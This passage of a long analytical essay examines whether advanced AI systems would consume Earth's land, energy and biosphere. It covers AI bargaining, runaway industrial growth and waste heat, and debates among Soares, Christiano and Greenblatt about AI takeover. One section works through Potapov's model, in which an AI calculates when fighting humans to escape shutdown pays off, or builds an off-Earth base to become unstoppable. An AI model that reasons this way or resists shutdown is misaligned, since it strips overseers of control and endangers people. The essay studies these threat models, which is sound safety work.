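In the single-prize example, suppose A's chance of winning is 75% if it attacks first but only 45% if B does. A now needs at least 65% of the prize to prefer peace to a surprise attack. B has a 55% chance if it attacks first, so it needs at least 45%. Together they need 110%, so no peaceful split can last. Fearon doubted that this problem often causes war by itself, since the European powers had lived with the same weapons for some time before 1914. But even a smaller first-strike advantage leaves fewer deals that both sides would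 keep, which makes the other problems harder to solve.

Strongholds can help restore stability. If buried backups and spare power stations reduced A's chance of winning to 65% when it attacked first and raised it to 55% when B attacked first, any split that gave A between 55% and 65% would again be stable. A's mountain is therefore most alarming while B doesn't have one. Sites that can survive an attack but can't launch one make peace easier, but they still use up land and materials.

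AI systems could do better or worse than states on this point, depending on the weapons. An AI with hidden copies in a hundred places is harder to destroy in one strike than a government in a capital city. But a software attack might take less than a second, leaving no time to check whether an alarm is false. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when high-speed computer trading helped cause a sudden fall in share prices.

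AI systems might also be able to do without an outside enforcer if they could prove that they had bound themselves to keep their promises. As the previous section explained, nobody knows whether they could prove this. An AI that could might also choose to change its own goals.

### Merging goals

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) imagines several superintelligent systems that each serve a different group of people. Competition between them could be disastrous for at least some of those people, so the systems may conclude that they need to cooperate. Hibbard suggests they might share their models of the world and negotiate a common utility function, much as people cooperate through politics and trade.

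The simplest such function is a weighted sum:

U = w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

Here *w* is the weight given to A's goals. Suppose A and B share 60 plots of desert and 40 of forest. A wants factories, and a factory on any plot is worth 1 to it. B wants wild forest, and each plot left standing is worth 3 to it. If they split each kind of land equally, A would have 50 factories, worth 50, and B would have 20 plots of forest, worth 60. If they merged their goals with equal weights, they would build on all the desert and leave all the forest. A's goals would then score 60 and B's 120.

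They could reach the same result by trading plots. A merger also gives them the same goals, so neither has a reason to cheat later and they can stop guarding their land against each other. They would then negotiate over the weight. A system that expected to win a war would presumably demand a larger one, so the merger could break down for the same reasons as any other deal.

Each side would also have to know that the other had really changed its goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI might have an instrumental reason to rewrite its own utility function, because this could help it cooperate, bargain and make promises. This would work only if others could see at least part of the function. The change might also help the AI make threats or resist blackmail, so a system that could rewrite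 its goals wouldn't necessarily be more peaceful.

Hibbard calls the choice between a single system and several competing ones a real dilemma. A single system would have absolute power over humanity and tempt people to abuse it, while the results of competition are very hard to predict. He also notes that the utility function of a system built for private owners might include only their interests, perhaps in proportion to their shares. If two such systems merged, the new utility function would include the interests of both sets of owners and nobody else's.

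### Who benefits from peace

A merged goal can't include anything that neither side valued. If B had wanted factories too, the merged system would have had no reason to leave any trees. Likewise, any other settlement protects third parties only if at least one side values them or needs something from them.

Limits on war could have the same gap. Goldstein explains that enemies often stop at obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas, and that these limits work best when both sides have similar things to lose. Two AIs could easily agree to spare each other's data centres. If neither cared about cities or forests, neither would gain from adding them to the agreement.

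Peace between AI systems might remove some protection for humans. Wu argues that an AI may stop a rival from exterminating humans if it thinks the rival would gain more from doing so than it would. If the AIs settled their differences, they could divide the gains and would lose that reason to interfere.

The European partition of Africa is an example of a settlement made at the expense of third parties. In 1884 and 1885, diplomats from 14 states, most of them European, met in Berlin to agree on rules for trade and new territorial claims in Africa. They invited no African governments. Over the next three decades, European powers settled most of their disputes over the continent by negotiation while conquering nearly all of it. They drew borders with little regard for the people who lived there, and took labour and raw materials.

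The signatories in Berlin had even promised to look after the welfare of African peoples, but King Leopold II of Belgium still ran the Congo on forced labour for years. He gave up the territory in 1908, after campaigners abroad turned public opinion against him. Ethiopia did better by making itself too strong to ignore. It defeated an Italian army in 1896, partly with weapons it had obtained from European states.

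In some ways, the comparison is too optimistic about the prospects for people and nature. Colonial rulers needed Africans to work in mines and on farms, and they needed breathable air and edible crops to survive. AI systems with automated industries might need none of these things. People could perhaps bargain as Ethiopia did while they still had something to offer or withhold, but ecosystems have no way to bargain.

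The comparison is too bleak in another way. Africans had no say in what European governments wanted, but people are building the AI systems that might one day negotiate over the Earth. Developers can't yet be sure a system will have the goals they intend, but they have a chance to influence what those systems value before they negotiate any agreement.

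## How fast growth would change land, heat and sunlight

Industrial expansion by AI systems would start from a small base. According to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. That is about 1.7% of the world's electricity, based on total demand reported in Changemakr Asia's *Global Electricity Demand Set to Accelerate Through 2027*. The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity. Their 2025 use averages about 0.055 terawatts. People use about 20 terawatts of energy of all kinds, and data centres account for roughly 0.3% of that.

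Generating that electricity also takes land and water. In *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report, Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues (2026) put the land footprint of data centres' electricity at 6,900 square kilometres in 2025 (reported in Insurance Journal, 2026). They expect it to exceed 14,500 square kilometres by 2030, which is still only about one part in 10,000 of the world's land.

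Rystad Energy's *Tech Thirst* estimates that cooling data centres used 222 billion litres of water in 2025. Generating their power used about 4.5 trillion litres more, according to an interview about the report on CJWW, a Canadian radio station. The total is around a thousandth of the fresh water people withdraw each year. Farming accounts for 72% of those withdrawals, according to UN figures in Smart Water Magazine's *Water stress and land degradation*.

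Local effects can be much larger. UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026) reports that data centres used 21% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, more than all its urban households, and that the grid operator has paused new approvals around Dublin until 2028.

Companies are driving this growth, not the goals of AI systems. The largest technology companies spent over $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects that spending to rise 75% in 2026. Many communities are resisting. Politis' *AI Data Centres Could Consume 945 TWh of Electricity by 2030* counts more than 300 US cities, towns and counties with bans or moratoriums on new data centres. In July, New York's governor signed an executive order imposing a moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind.

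### How fast automated industry could grow

The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI might raise world energy demand by 1 to 4% by 2035. The argument about resources depends on far faster growth, in which machines build the factories that build more machines.

The most detailed estimate comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. He assumes AI that can do any human work at a competitive cost, including operating robots. He then calculates the fastest rate at which the whole system of industries could produce more of itself, using US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aircraft factory, for example, buys aluminium, and a smelter buys electricity and ore. With today's methods and robots in place of workers, output would double about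 once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time.

Today's economy grows much more slowly because it can't manufacture workers. It consumes about four-fifths of its output, since nobody would be available to run extra factories. Robots would remove that limit. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. An economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months.

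Growth would be slower at first, because the robots and the tools to make them don't exist yet. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second. An economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

Energy is the tightest constraint, so Binder examined how far better technology could relax it in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*. A power source has to repay the energy used to build it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it pays for itself in ten days. Even if all its output goes into making more panels, their number can't grow by more than a tenth per day, which means a doubling time of at least

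10 days × ln 2 ≈ 7 days

Today's panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, partly because manufacturers build them to survive decades of weather. Binder's design is a plastic film that robots would unroll and staple to the ground. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre and lasts one year. A system that includes the film, batteries, 1,000 kilometres of power lines and the factories to build it all could double in as little as 16 days.

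That is a limit on energy supply, not a forecast for the economy. The film relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and the battery design uses a catalyst that researchers have tested for only a few hundred hours. Binder also thinks robots and chips might be harder to make quickly than panels, because their supply chains are longer.

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* reports that robot production now doubles about every three years and can't grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of high-precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints, limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. In Binder's model, production of all kinds of robots reaches tens of millions within a few years. If those robots needed the same gears, suppliers would have to expand at least twentyfold.

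Other sceptics doubt that the process would start so quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, weighed nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, to the idea that AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold. They found such growth plausible but thought high confidence in it unwarranted. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* expects AI to speed up progress considerably, but forecasts growth orders of magnitude lower than theirs.

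Binder answers several of these objections. If people still had to do one task in 20, freed workers could move into it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. Mining is only about 1% of output, so more expensive minerals would slow growth very little. Regulation would delay the expansion, but Binder expects some country to allow it, for reasons like those in the section on races. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, comments that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, because the tables describe what a fully automated economy could do, and nobody has built even a small one.

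The physical effects depend mostly on how many times energy use doubles rather than how fast. The calculations below use one doubling a year as the fast case and 2% growth a year, or one doubling every 35 years, as the slow case.

### The heat budget

Almost all the energy people use ends up as waste heat, whether it passes through a chip, a motor or a furnace. Better engineering can get more computing out of each joule, but it doesn't stop that energy from becoming heat. A planet can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space. DSHR's Blog (2026) discusses an argument by Nachtrieb and Smith, who call this constraint the "Kelvin Limit" on the growth of data centres.

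The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Humans use 20 terawatts of energy, one six-thousandth of that. This is too little to explain present global warming, which comes mainly from greenhouse gases. Energy use would have to grow 60-fold, or about six doublings, to reach 1% of absorbed sunlight (1,200 terawatts).

The heat an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The Earth radiates to space as if it were at about 255 kelvin (−18 °C), so if it has 1% more heat to shed, its temperature has to rise by about

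(255 / 4) × 0.01 ≈ 0.6 °C

This leaves out feedbacks, such as warmer air holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. If the climate responded to heat from machines roughly as it does to heat trapped by carbon dioxide, the eventual warming would be about 2 °C, on top of the warming people have already caused.

Six doublings would take six years in the fast case and about 210 in the slow one. The oceans would delay the warming because water heats slowly. This delay would hardly matter in the slow case, but in the fast case energy use could double several more times before the full warming from any given level of use arrived. Waiting for clear signs of trouble would then mean acting when the economy was already producing far more heat than had caused them.

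Even the slow case can't continue forever. Do the Math, a physics blog, points out that within 1,400 years, growth of 2.3% a year would require as much power as the sun produces. If a power plant on Earth produced that much, the Earth's surface would have to be hotter than the sun's.

### Heat that was already here

Only some energy sources add heat to the Earth. Zhu and Zhu (2026) note in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that fossil fuels and nuclear fission release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the ground, while solar and wind power redirect energy that has already arrived from the sun. Fusion would also add heat, and so would power beamed down from space, which would bring in sunlight that would otherwise have missed the Earth.

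Solar panels add heat to the planet when they are darker than the ground they cover. Generating the electricity only moves heat, because the sunlight a panel converts becomes heat wherever someone uses the electricity. Suppose bright desert receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre and reflects 35% of it, while panels reflect only 10%. Covering the desert with panels raises the sunlight absorbed from 130 watts per square metre to 180. The extra 50 watts is more than the electricity produced, which would be about 40 watts for Binder's film. Replacing a dark forest with the same panels would add almost no heat.

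Land area also limits ground solar. At 40 watts per square metre, supplying today's 20 terawatts would take about 500,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Spain. Covering all the land on Earth would give about 6,000 terawatts, so an economy powered this way would run out of land between its eighth and ninth doubling. It would then have to build panels over the sea or use sources that add heat. The table compares an economy that runs entirely on sources that add heat, such as fusion, with one that runs entirely on the film.

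| Doublings | Energy use (terawatts) | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming if all of it is new heat, before feedbacks | Share of land if all of it is solar film | Years, doubling yearly | Years, growing 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 160 | 0.1% | 0.1 °C | 3% | 3 | 105 |
| 6 | 1,280 | 1.1% | 0.7 °C | 21% | 6 | 210 |
| 8 | 5,120 | 4.3% | 2.7 °C | 86% | 8 | 280 |
| 10 | 20,480 | 17% | 10 °C | More than all of it | 10 | 350 |
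| 13 | 163,840 | 137% | 61 °C | More than all of it | 13 | 455 |

### Would it boil the oceans?

People who worry about runaway industrial growth sometimes say it would boil the oceans. Taken literally, this needs an enormous amount of energy. The oceans contain about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of water. Each kilogram takes about 0.4 million joules to bring to boiling point and another 2.3 million to turn into steam, so the total is

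1.4 × 10²¹ × 2.7 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁷ joules

At the present 20 terawatts, this would take six million years, even if no heat escaped. With as much power as the Earth absorbs from the sun, it would take about 1,000 years.

An economy that doubled every year would release enough energy to boil away the oceans after 22 years. By then it would be producing about 700 times as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the sun, and the planet would have to be hotter than 1,000 °C to radiate that much. That is hot enough to melt aluminium, so the machines would fail long before the oceans were gone.

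A more serious threshold, called a runaway greenhouse, comes much earlier. A warmer planet normally sheds more heat, which stops it from warming indefinitely. But as the air fills with water vapour, less of the surface's heat can escape directly to space. In climate models, a very humid atmosphere can't radiate more than about 280 to 300 watts per square metre, however hot the surface gets. If the Earth has more heat than that to shed, it keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated.

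The Earth now absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, and an extra 40 to 60 watts per square metre of heat from energy use could be enough to make the sea eventually evaporate. That is 17 to 25% of absorbed sunlight, or 20,000 to 30,000 terawatts, which energy use would reach after about ten or eleven doublings. Clouds and patches of dry air make the exact threshold uncertain. Past it, sunlight would provide most of the energy to evaporate the sea, though this would still take thousands of years.

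Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* assumes that energy use grows tenfold every century and predicts that Earth's surface will reach the boiling point of water in about 400 years. The fourth-power rule gives around 86 °C for that date, so the prediction is roughly right. But at the same growth rate, energy use would pass the runaway threshold about a century earlier.

None of this would matter to the people and animals alive at the start of the process. Ten doublings would warm the planet by about 10 °C, not counting feedbacks, and far less warming would ruin harvests and make summers deadly in much of the tropics.

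### Farms that no longer pay

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which humans die out even though the oceans remain and nobody intends to kill anyone. Robots become common assistants and friends, and some countries grant them legal rights. The robots join the workforce as legal persons, vote and hold office. Soon they produce and buy most of the economy's output, and humans become a minority of both customers and voters.

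In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels then pays better than growing food on it. Pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines also increases. People protest, but they have no economic or political power left. Within a few years of the farming industry's collapse, most of the remaining people starve or die of other side effects.

Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to prevent rather than a prediction, and some of their dates already look too early. In their scenario, robots make up perhaps 2% of the human-shaped figures in big cities soon after 2027. A city of five million would then have about 100,000 robots, which would take nearly six years to build at the world's current rate of humanoid production, based on Epoch AI's figures.

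The economics of replacing crops with solar panels is less far-fetched than the dates. A hectare of wheat yields about 3.5 tonnes a year, worth perhaps $900. A hectare of ordinary solar farm produces about 100 kilowatts on average, which at three cents per kilowatt-hour earns about $26,000 a year before the cost of the panels. Most farmland isn't converted today because demand for electricity is limited, panels and power lines are expensive, and planning laws restrict what owners can build. An automated economy that could use any amount of power would remove the limit on demand and make cost less of an obstacle.

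Food prices would rise as food became scarcer, which would help farmers compete for land. The same hectare of wheat provides enough calories for about 13 people. To outbid the solar farm, those 13 people would each have to pay around $2,000 a year, which most people in rich countries could afford and the world's poorest could not. The outcome depends on whether people still have incomes and whether they still have the votes to keep land for farming even if another use would earn more.

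Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, gives a reason why they might lose their incomes. Pueyo, an ecologist, imagines that engineers have solved the technical problem of giving AI systems the goals they intend, and that superintelligence arrives in an economy where governments leave nearly everything to markets. Firms that keep more of their earnings grow faster and displace the rest, which is a selection effect of the kind described earlier. In slightly simplified notation, the earnings that all firms keep are

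RE = F(R, L, K) − wL − (i + δ)K − g

F is what firms produce from natural resources R, labour L and capital K, which includes intelligent machines. From this they subtract wages w, payments to investors i, wear on their machines δ, and taxes g. People get a share of the output through wages, dividends and taxes, and Pueyo expects selection to push all three down. On this account, even wealthy shareholders would not be safe, because firms that paid no dividends to households would outgrow those that did.

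Bostrom argued that output would be so vast that even a tiny share would make people rich. Pueyo replies that this fails if the growth is in something like online services while food remains limited by land and energy. People with a small share would then have to bid for food against much richer buyers. Pueyo compares this to the part biofuels played in recent famines, when the same crops were in demand for both fuel and food.

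Pueyo also thinks that very advanced technology would reduce most shortages to a shortage of energy. Firms could recover metals scattered in the environment, for example, if they had enough energy. Limits on growth would probably loosen just after superintelligence arrived, but the economy could then grow so fast that waste heat soon became a limit. Greater efficiency wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since firms that needed less energy for each product might make more products. This is already happening with AI. According to the IEA, the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025.

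The thought experiment assumes almost no political restraint, so it can't be used to estimate how likely such an economy is. Pueyo also allows for a milder course, in which an economy of intelligent machines becomes more capable without using more resources. Something similar happens in mature ecosystems, where total growth stops while species that process more information replace simpler ones.

### Mines, fumes and shade

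A system using Binder's film to produce 1,000 terawatts would cover about a sixth of the land and contain 884 million tonnes of copper, close to the 980 million tonnes in known reserves. Miners process about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper, so they would have to process around 180 billion tonnes of rock, nearly twice the weight of all the materials people now extract in a year. The damage would be severe around the mines but would cover a much smaller area than the panels.

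The pollution in Critch and Tsimerman's story could come from several sources. Copper ore usually contains sulphur, and smelting it without filters would release about two tonnes of sulphur dioxide per tonne of metal. The acid fumes damage machines as well as lungs, so even an agent indifferent to human health would have some reason to capture them. It would have less reason to contain the lead in the film. Covering all land with the film would take about 2.4 grams of lead per square metre, which would roughly double the natural level if it washed into the top ten centimetres of soil. Losing one generation of panels this way might do modest harm, but losing a new generation every year for a decade would do much more. However, lead is scarce enough on this scale that the owners would probably want to recover it.

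Carbon dioxide is the clearest example of a pollutant that harms life but not machines. People now burn about 10 billion tonnes of fossil carbon a year, and Binder estimates reserves at about a trillion tonnes. If burning doubled every year, the reserves would last about six years. Climate scientists estimate that each trillion tonnes of carbon warms the planet by about 1.6 °C, so burning the reserves could more than double the warming so far without any new technology.

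Oxygen, which runs down in Critch's story of automated firms, would last far longer. Burning all those reserves would use up only about 0.3% of the oxygen in the air. Smelting metals wouldn't deplete it either, because most ores already contain oxygen and lose it when they become metal. People would run out of breathable air only if the machines removed far more oxygen than ordinary industry would use.

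Machines could also block sunlight before it reaches the ground. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects predictions from people who expect AI to cause human extinction. One is that AI systems will cover the Earth with data centres and level cities to make room. Another is that they will capture all of the sun's light, leaving none for life on Earth.

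Losing a tenth of its sunlight would cool the Earth by nearly 7 °C, not counting climate feedbacks. That is slightly more than the temperature difference between the last ice age and recent centuries. To block that much sunlight, panels or mirrors near the Earth would have to cover almost 13 million square kilometres, an area larger than Europe.

Shade could also offset the warming from waste heat. An economy producing 12,000 terawatts from fusion could keep the average temperature steady by blocking 10% of sunlight, which would suit machines that run better at cooler temperatures. But plants would get 10% less light, and the weather would change because the heat would come from different places.

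### What would fail first

The earliest danger to wild species is the loss of land. Planners who wanted to spare farms would build on deserts, savannah and forest, where the animals can't bid for the land or vote on its use. The Sahara alone could supply about 90 terawatts from ordinary solar farms, enough for present energy use to double twice.

People would next feel the pressure through food. After three doublings, ordinary solar farms would cover an area equal to all the world's cropland. With Binder's film, reaching that area would take five doublings. Food prices would rise well before the land ran out, because flat, sunny sites near water and power lines suit both farmers and builders.

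Carbon dioxide would become a problem at about the same time, or earlier if the expansion began with coal and gas. That is likely if speed matters most, because in Binder's tables fossil fuels allow faster growth than present solar panels. The timing of toxic pollution is harder to predict, since it depends on what the factories make and what their owners filter. Near mines and smelters, it could do serious harm from the first doubling.

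Waste heat becomes a global danger between the sixth and eighth doublings. An economy powered by fusion could reach that point while using much less land, so heat might endanger its neighbours before they ran short of food. Large-scale shading from space would probably come later, because it needs an industry in orbit. A runaway greenhouse effect would follow at about the tenth or eleventh doubling, and everything living in the oceans would die long before they boiled away.

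The time between the early harms and the late ones depends on the speed of growth. At 2% a year, the first serious effects of waste heat would come about a century after the loss of an area the size of the world's cropland. With yearly doublings, governments would have about three years between the two.

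## Whether the Earth would be spared

The sixth premise is that no agent able to spare the Earth would give up the Earth's resources to do so. Many people find this hard to believe. The Earth is a tiny part of what an advanced AI could use, so an AI that cared about it even slightly might leave it alone.

### A small share of a large supply

The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that AI systems needn't compete with people for resources, because nearly all the matter and energy within reach is in space. The Earth makes up only about 0.2% of the mass of the planets, and the sun is more than 700 times as heavy as all the planets put together. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, work out how much of the sun's light reaches the Earth. They divide the area of the Earth's disc by the area of an imaginary sphere around the sun that passes through the Earth:

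πR² / (4πd²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Here *R* is the Earth's radius and *d* is its distance from the sun. For every unit of sunlight that reaches the Earth, about two billion units miss it.

Yudkowsky used the same fraction in 2024 to argue that abundance would not protect us. He imagined an AI that surrounds the sun with solar collectors, known as a Dyson swarm. To keep the Earth lit, the AI would have to leave a gap, giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy. The same share of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky put at $170 billion, is $77. Arnault wouldn't miss that amount, but his wealth alone wouldn't lead him to give it to you.

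Some readers pointed out that Arnault has given around $100 million to charity, so an equally generous AI might well leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. But Arnault gives to causes he cares about, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument. Being able to afford a gift isn't a reason to give it, so the comparison doesn't show whether an AI would have a reason to spare the Earth.

An AI that wanted people to live could keep them alive even if it had only one planet, so the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body uses about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky estimates that eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

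Yudkowsky argues that comparative advantage does not guarantee that people could buy their sunlight from an AI. Comparative advantage is the economic result that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but he says it assumes that both countries go on existing. Suppose a horse can still do $3 worth of work a day after its owner buys a tractor, but its hay costs $5 a day. The owner saves money by getting rid of the horse, even though it can still do useful work. In the same way, people would have to produce something worth more to the AI than whatever it could make from their land and sunlight.

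Soares adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a sufficiently capable AI could turn the atoms in human bodies into a better trading partner, or into a machine that didn't need paying. Many horses survived the arrival of the car mainly because some people like horses, rather than because their work was still needed.

### Industry starts on the ground

Even an AI that expected to get nearly all its resources from space would have to start with the mines, factories and launch sites on Earth. Whether the Earth was spared would therefore depend on how much the AI built here before it left.

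In Nachtrieb and Smith's simulation, AI's demand for energy grows by 15% a year and all other demand by 2%. Solar panels cover the planet's land by about 2100, and fusion uses up the deuterium in the oceans by about 2200. They describe collecting sunlight in space as the obvious next step. If total energy use grew by 15% a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years, and even using the sun's entire output would allow only another 133 years of growth.

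The simulation doesn't show that industry would fill the Earth first. It has no prices for panels in orbit and panels in a desert, so we can't use it to predict when a company or an AI would choose one over the other. It also leaves out pollution and climate change, which might give people a reason to move industry into space sooner. Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company that would benefit from such a move.

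Computing in space was still largely at the planning stage when Nachtrieb and Smith wrote in April 2026. SpaceX had applied to the US communications regulator for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres, describing it as a step towards a civilisation that uses all the power of its star. Lonestar Data Holdings also has plans for computing in space. Satellites can get nearly constant sunlight without using land, local power grids or cooling water, but in a vacuum they can shed heat only by radiating it.

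The physics would allow heavy industry to leave the Earth early. Lifting a kilogram clear of the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules. An economy that used 1,200 terawatts would be at about the level where waste heat becomes a global danger. If it put 1% of that power into launches, and only 5% of the launch energy ended up in the cargo, it could lift about 300 million tonnes a year. Rockets now carry a few thousand tonnes a year into orbit.

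An AI in a hurry might still prefer to put that 1% into more factories on Earth. Self-copying probes like Bostrom's would make it easier to leave early. But sending machines to space only gives the AI a second place to expand, unless it has a reason to stop building on Earth.

### An AI that would rather leave

Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that the prospect of leaving Earth could make an AI less likely to attack people. The argument builds on a model by Saklakov in which an AI either works under human control, with some chance of being shut down in each period, or takes a one-time loss by fighting to remove that risk.

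With made-up numbers, suppose the AI gets 1 unit of value for every year it operates, and values each year at 99% of the year before. Under human control it has a 1% chance of being shut down each year. Obeying for ever is then worth

1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50

If the AI fights, it removes the risk and gets 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, minus whatever it loses in the fight. So it should fight if it would lose less than about 50.

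Now suppose the AI can cooperate for 20 years while it builds an independent base in space, after which nobody can shut it down. Cooperation is then worth about 84, so the AI should fight only if its losses from fighting would be less than about 16. Those losses would probably also be higher than before, since a war would cut the AI off from the factories it needs to build the base.

Potapov thinks the AI would at first depend on Earth for precision parts and tools, then gradually replace them with its own. Mars is one possible site because it has carbon dioxide, water ice and a wide range of minerals. The project might take several decades to a century.

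This is a good reason to doubt that a capable AI would attack people early on, but a weaker reason to expect the Earth to survive. A peaceful AI that spent decades building rockets would need a great deal of metal and power from Earth, and industry that doubled every year could cover the land and overheat the planet well within that time. An AI that no longer needed the Earth would also have no reason to protect it. Potapov accepts that people's relations with an independent AI would depend on whether its goals were compatible with theirs.

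As with other rapid shifts in power, people who expected to grow weaker might also strike first and shut the AI down before the base was finished.

### Going down instead of out

Reser (2022), in *An Artificial Intelligence That Simulates Human Working Memory*, suggests that people could give or sell AI systems the Earth's crust, mantle and core. The machines would tunnel downwards and turn rock into hardware without harming life on the surface. Reser proposes going underground because leaving the planet would be difficult and slow.

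Living things occupy a very thin layer of the Earth, so plenty of rock could be left to machines, but energy would be harder to provide. Only about 47 terawatts of heat naturally flows out of the Earth's interior, a little more than twice what people use now. Machines that needed more would have to tap the planet's stored heat faster or bring in fuel, and their waste heat would eventually have to pass through the surface to reach space. The heat budget in the previous section would therefore limit an underground industry much as it limits one above ground. Cooling would also be harder underground, because the crust gets roughly 25 °C hotter with every kilometre of depth.

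The plan might work for a modest number of machines whose goals could be satisfied, or for a population that had agreed to limit its use of power. But an AI whose goal was to have as much computing power as possible would soon have a use for the surface too, at least for getting rid of heat.

### The empty sky

If advanced AI systems usually consumed everything within reach, we might expect to see signs of it elsewhere in the galaxy. Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, estimates that self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could settle the whole Milky Way in about 500,000 years, a very short time compared with the galaxy's age. Yet astronomers have found no civilisation that uses a galaxy's worth of stars, and nobody has consumed our solar system for raw materials. The Fermi paradox is the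 puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations if old ones are common.

Vallstrom suggests that old civilisations and their AI systems exist but have little reason to take more resources, because extra resources eventually bring them almost no benefit and cooperation becomes easier as they get richer. Vallstrom counts returns as diminishing only if they grow more slowly than every root of the resources (the square root, the cube root and so on), as the logarithm does. Studies have found that people's satisfaction with life rises roughly with the logarithm of their income, so going from $20,000 a year to $40,000 adds about as much as going from $200,000 to $400,000.

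But a logarithm never stops rising, so an AI with this kind of goal, like the earlier agent with its power stations, would keep expanding unless doing so had some real downside.

A simpler explanation for why we see no other advanced civilisations is that none exist. Vallstrom cites a survey in which 87% of astrobiologists agreed that extraterrestrial life is likely, but most of that life could be microbes. If there are many advanced civilisations, restraint explains why we don't see them only if nearly all of them are restrained, because a single exception could have spread across the galaxy. We should also expect to find ourselves on a planet that nobody has consumed, since a consumed planet would have no observers.

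Even if Vallstrom is right that AI systems usually stop short of taking a galaxy, they might still have built over their home planets first. From Earth, a civilisation that ruined one world and then stopped would be as hard to see as one that never ruined any.

### What it would cost to leave the Earth alone

Soares argues that an indifferent AI would have more than one reason not to spare the Earth. Even if the AI never burned the biosphere for fuel, life on Earth would freeze once the AI used all the sun's light. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another, which could become a serious rival. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to take people apart than to watch them closely enough to prevent this.

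Shulman disputed that last point in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*. He argued that even several superintelligent police per person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. An AI willing to feed people could therefore guard them too for little extra energy.

In a reply to Soares there, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's total resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Sparing people would set the AI back mainly by slowing its growth, because the fastest possible expansion would wreck the places where people live. He thought that keeping the Earth livable enough for people to survive would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year.

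Such a delay would matter very little, as a rough calculation shows. Because the universe is expanding, a civilisation that left today at close to the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now about 16 billion light years away. If it left a year later, that distance would shrink by about one light year, and the volume of space within its reach by about three parts in 16 billion, or one part in five billion. A month's delay would reduce the volume by one part in 60 billion.

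For comparison, a trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people already spend far more than this on things they care about only slightly, such as the environment or the gods of other cultures. He argues that when sparing people would take so few resources, even a tiny preference about whether they live or die would matter more than what the AI could gain by killing them.

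Soares answered that he had only meant to explain what a completely indifferent AI would do. The two mostly agree about that case but disagree about how likely an AI is to care a little. Soares thinks getting an AI to care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it good goals in general. He also thinks an AI that cared about something vaguely like people might replace them with a version it liked better, much as the agent in the Bit Universe turned 1010 into 1111.

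An AI that cared about nature might not leave the Earth as it is. People who say they want to preserve nature might still remove predators or plant the flowers they find prettiest. An AI with a slight fondness for forests might want to improve them in even stranger ways.

### Saving the Earth, people or minds

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes what an AI with a slight concern for people might do. Preventing severe damage to the Earth's environment would take the most resources. Keeping people alive in shelters would take fewer, and scanning their brains and running them as software would take the fewest. Greenblatt guesses that preserving the Earth would use less than a billionth of the AI's long-run resources, and that storing minds might use a trillionth or less. By the calculation above, a billionth is equivalent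 to a delay of about five years.

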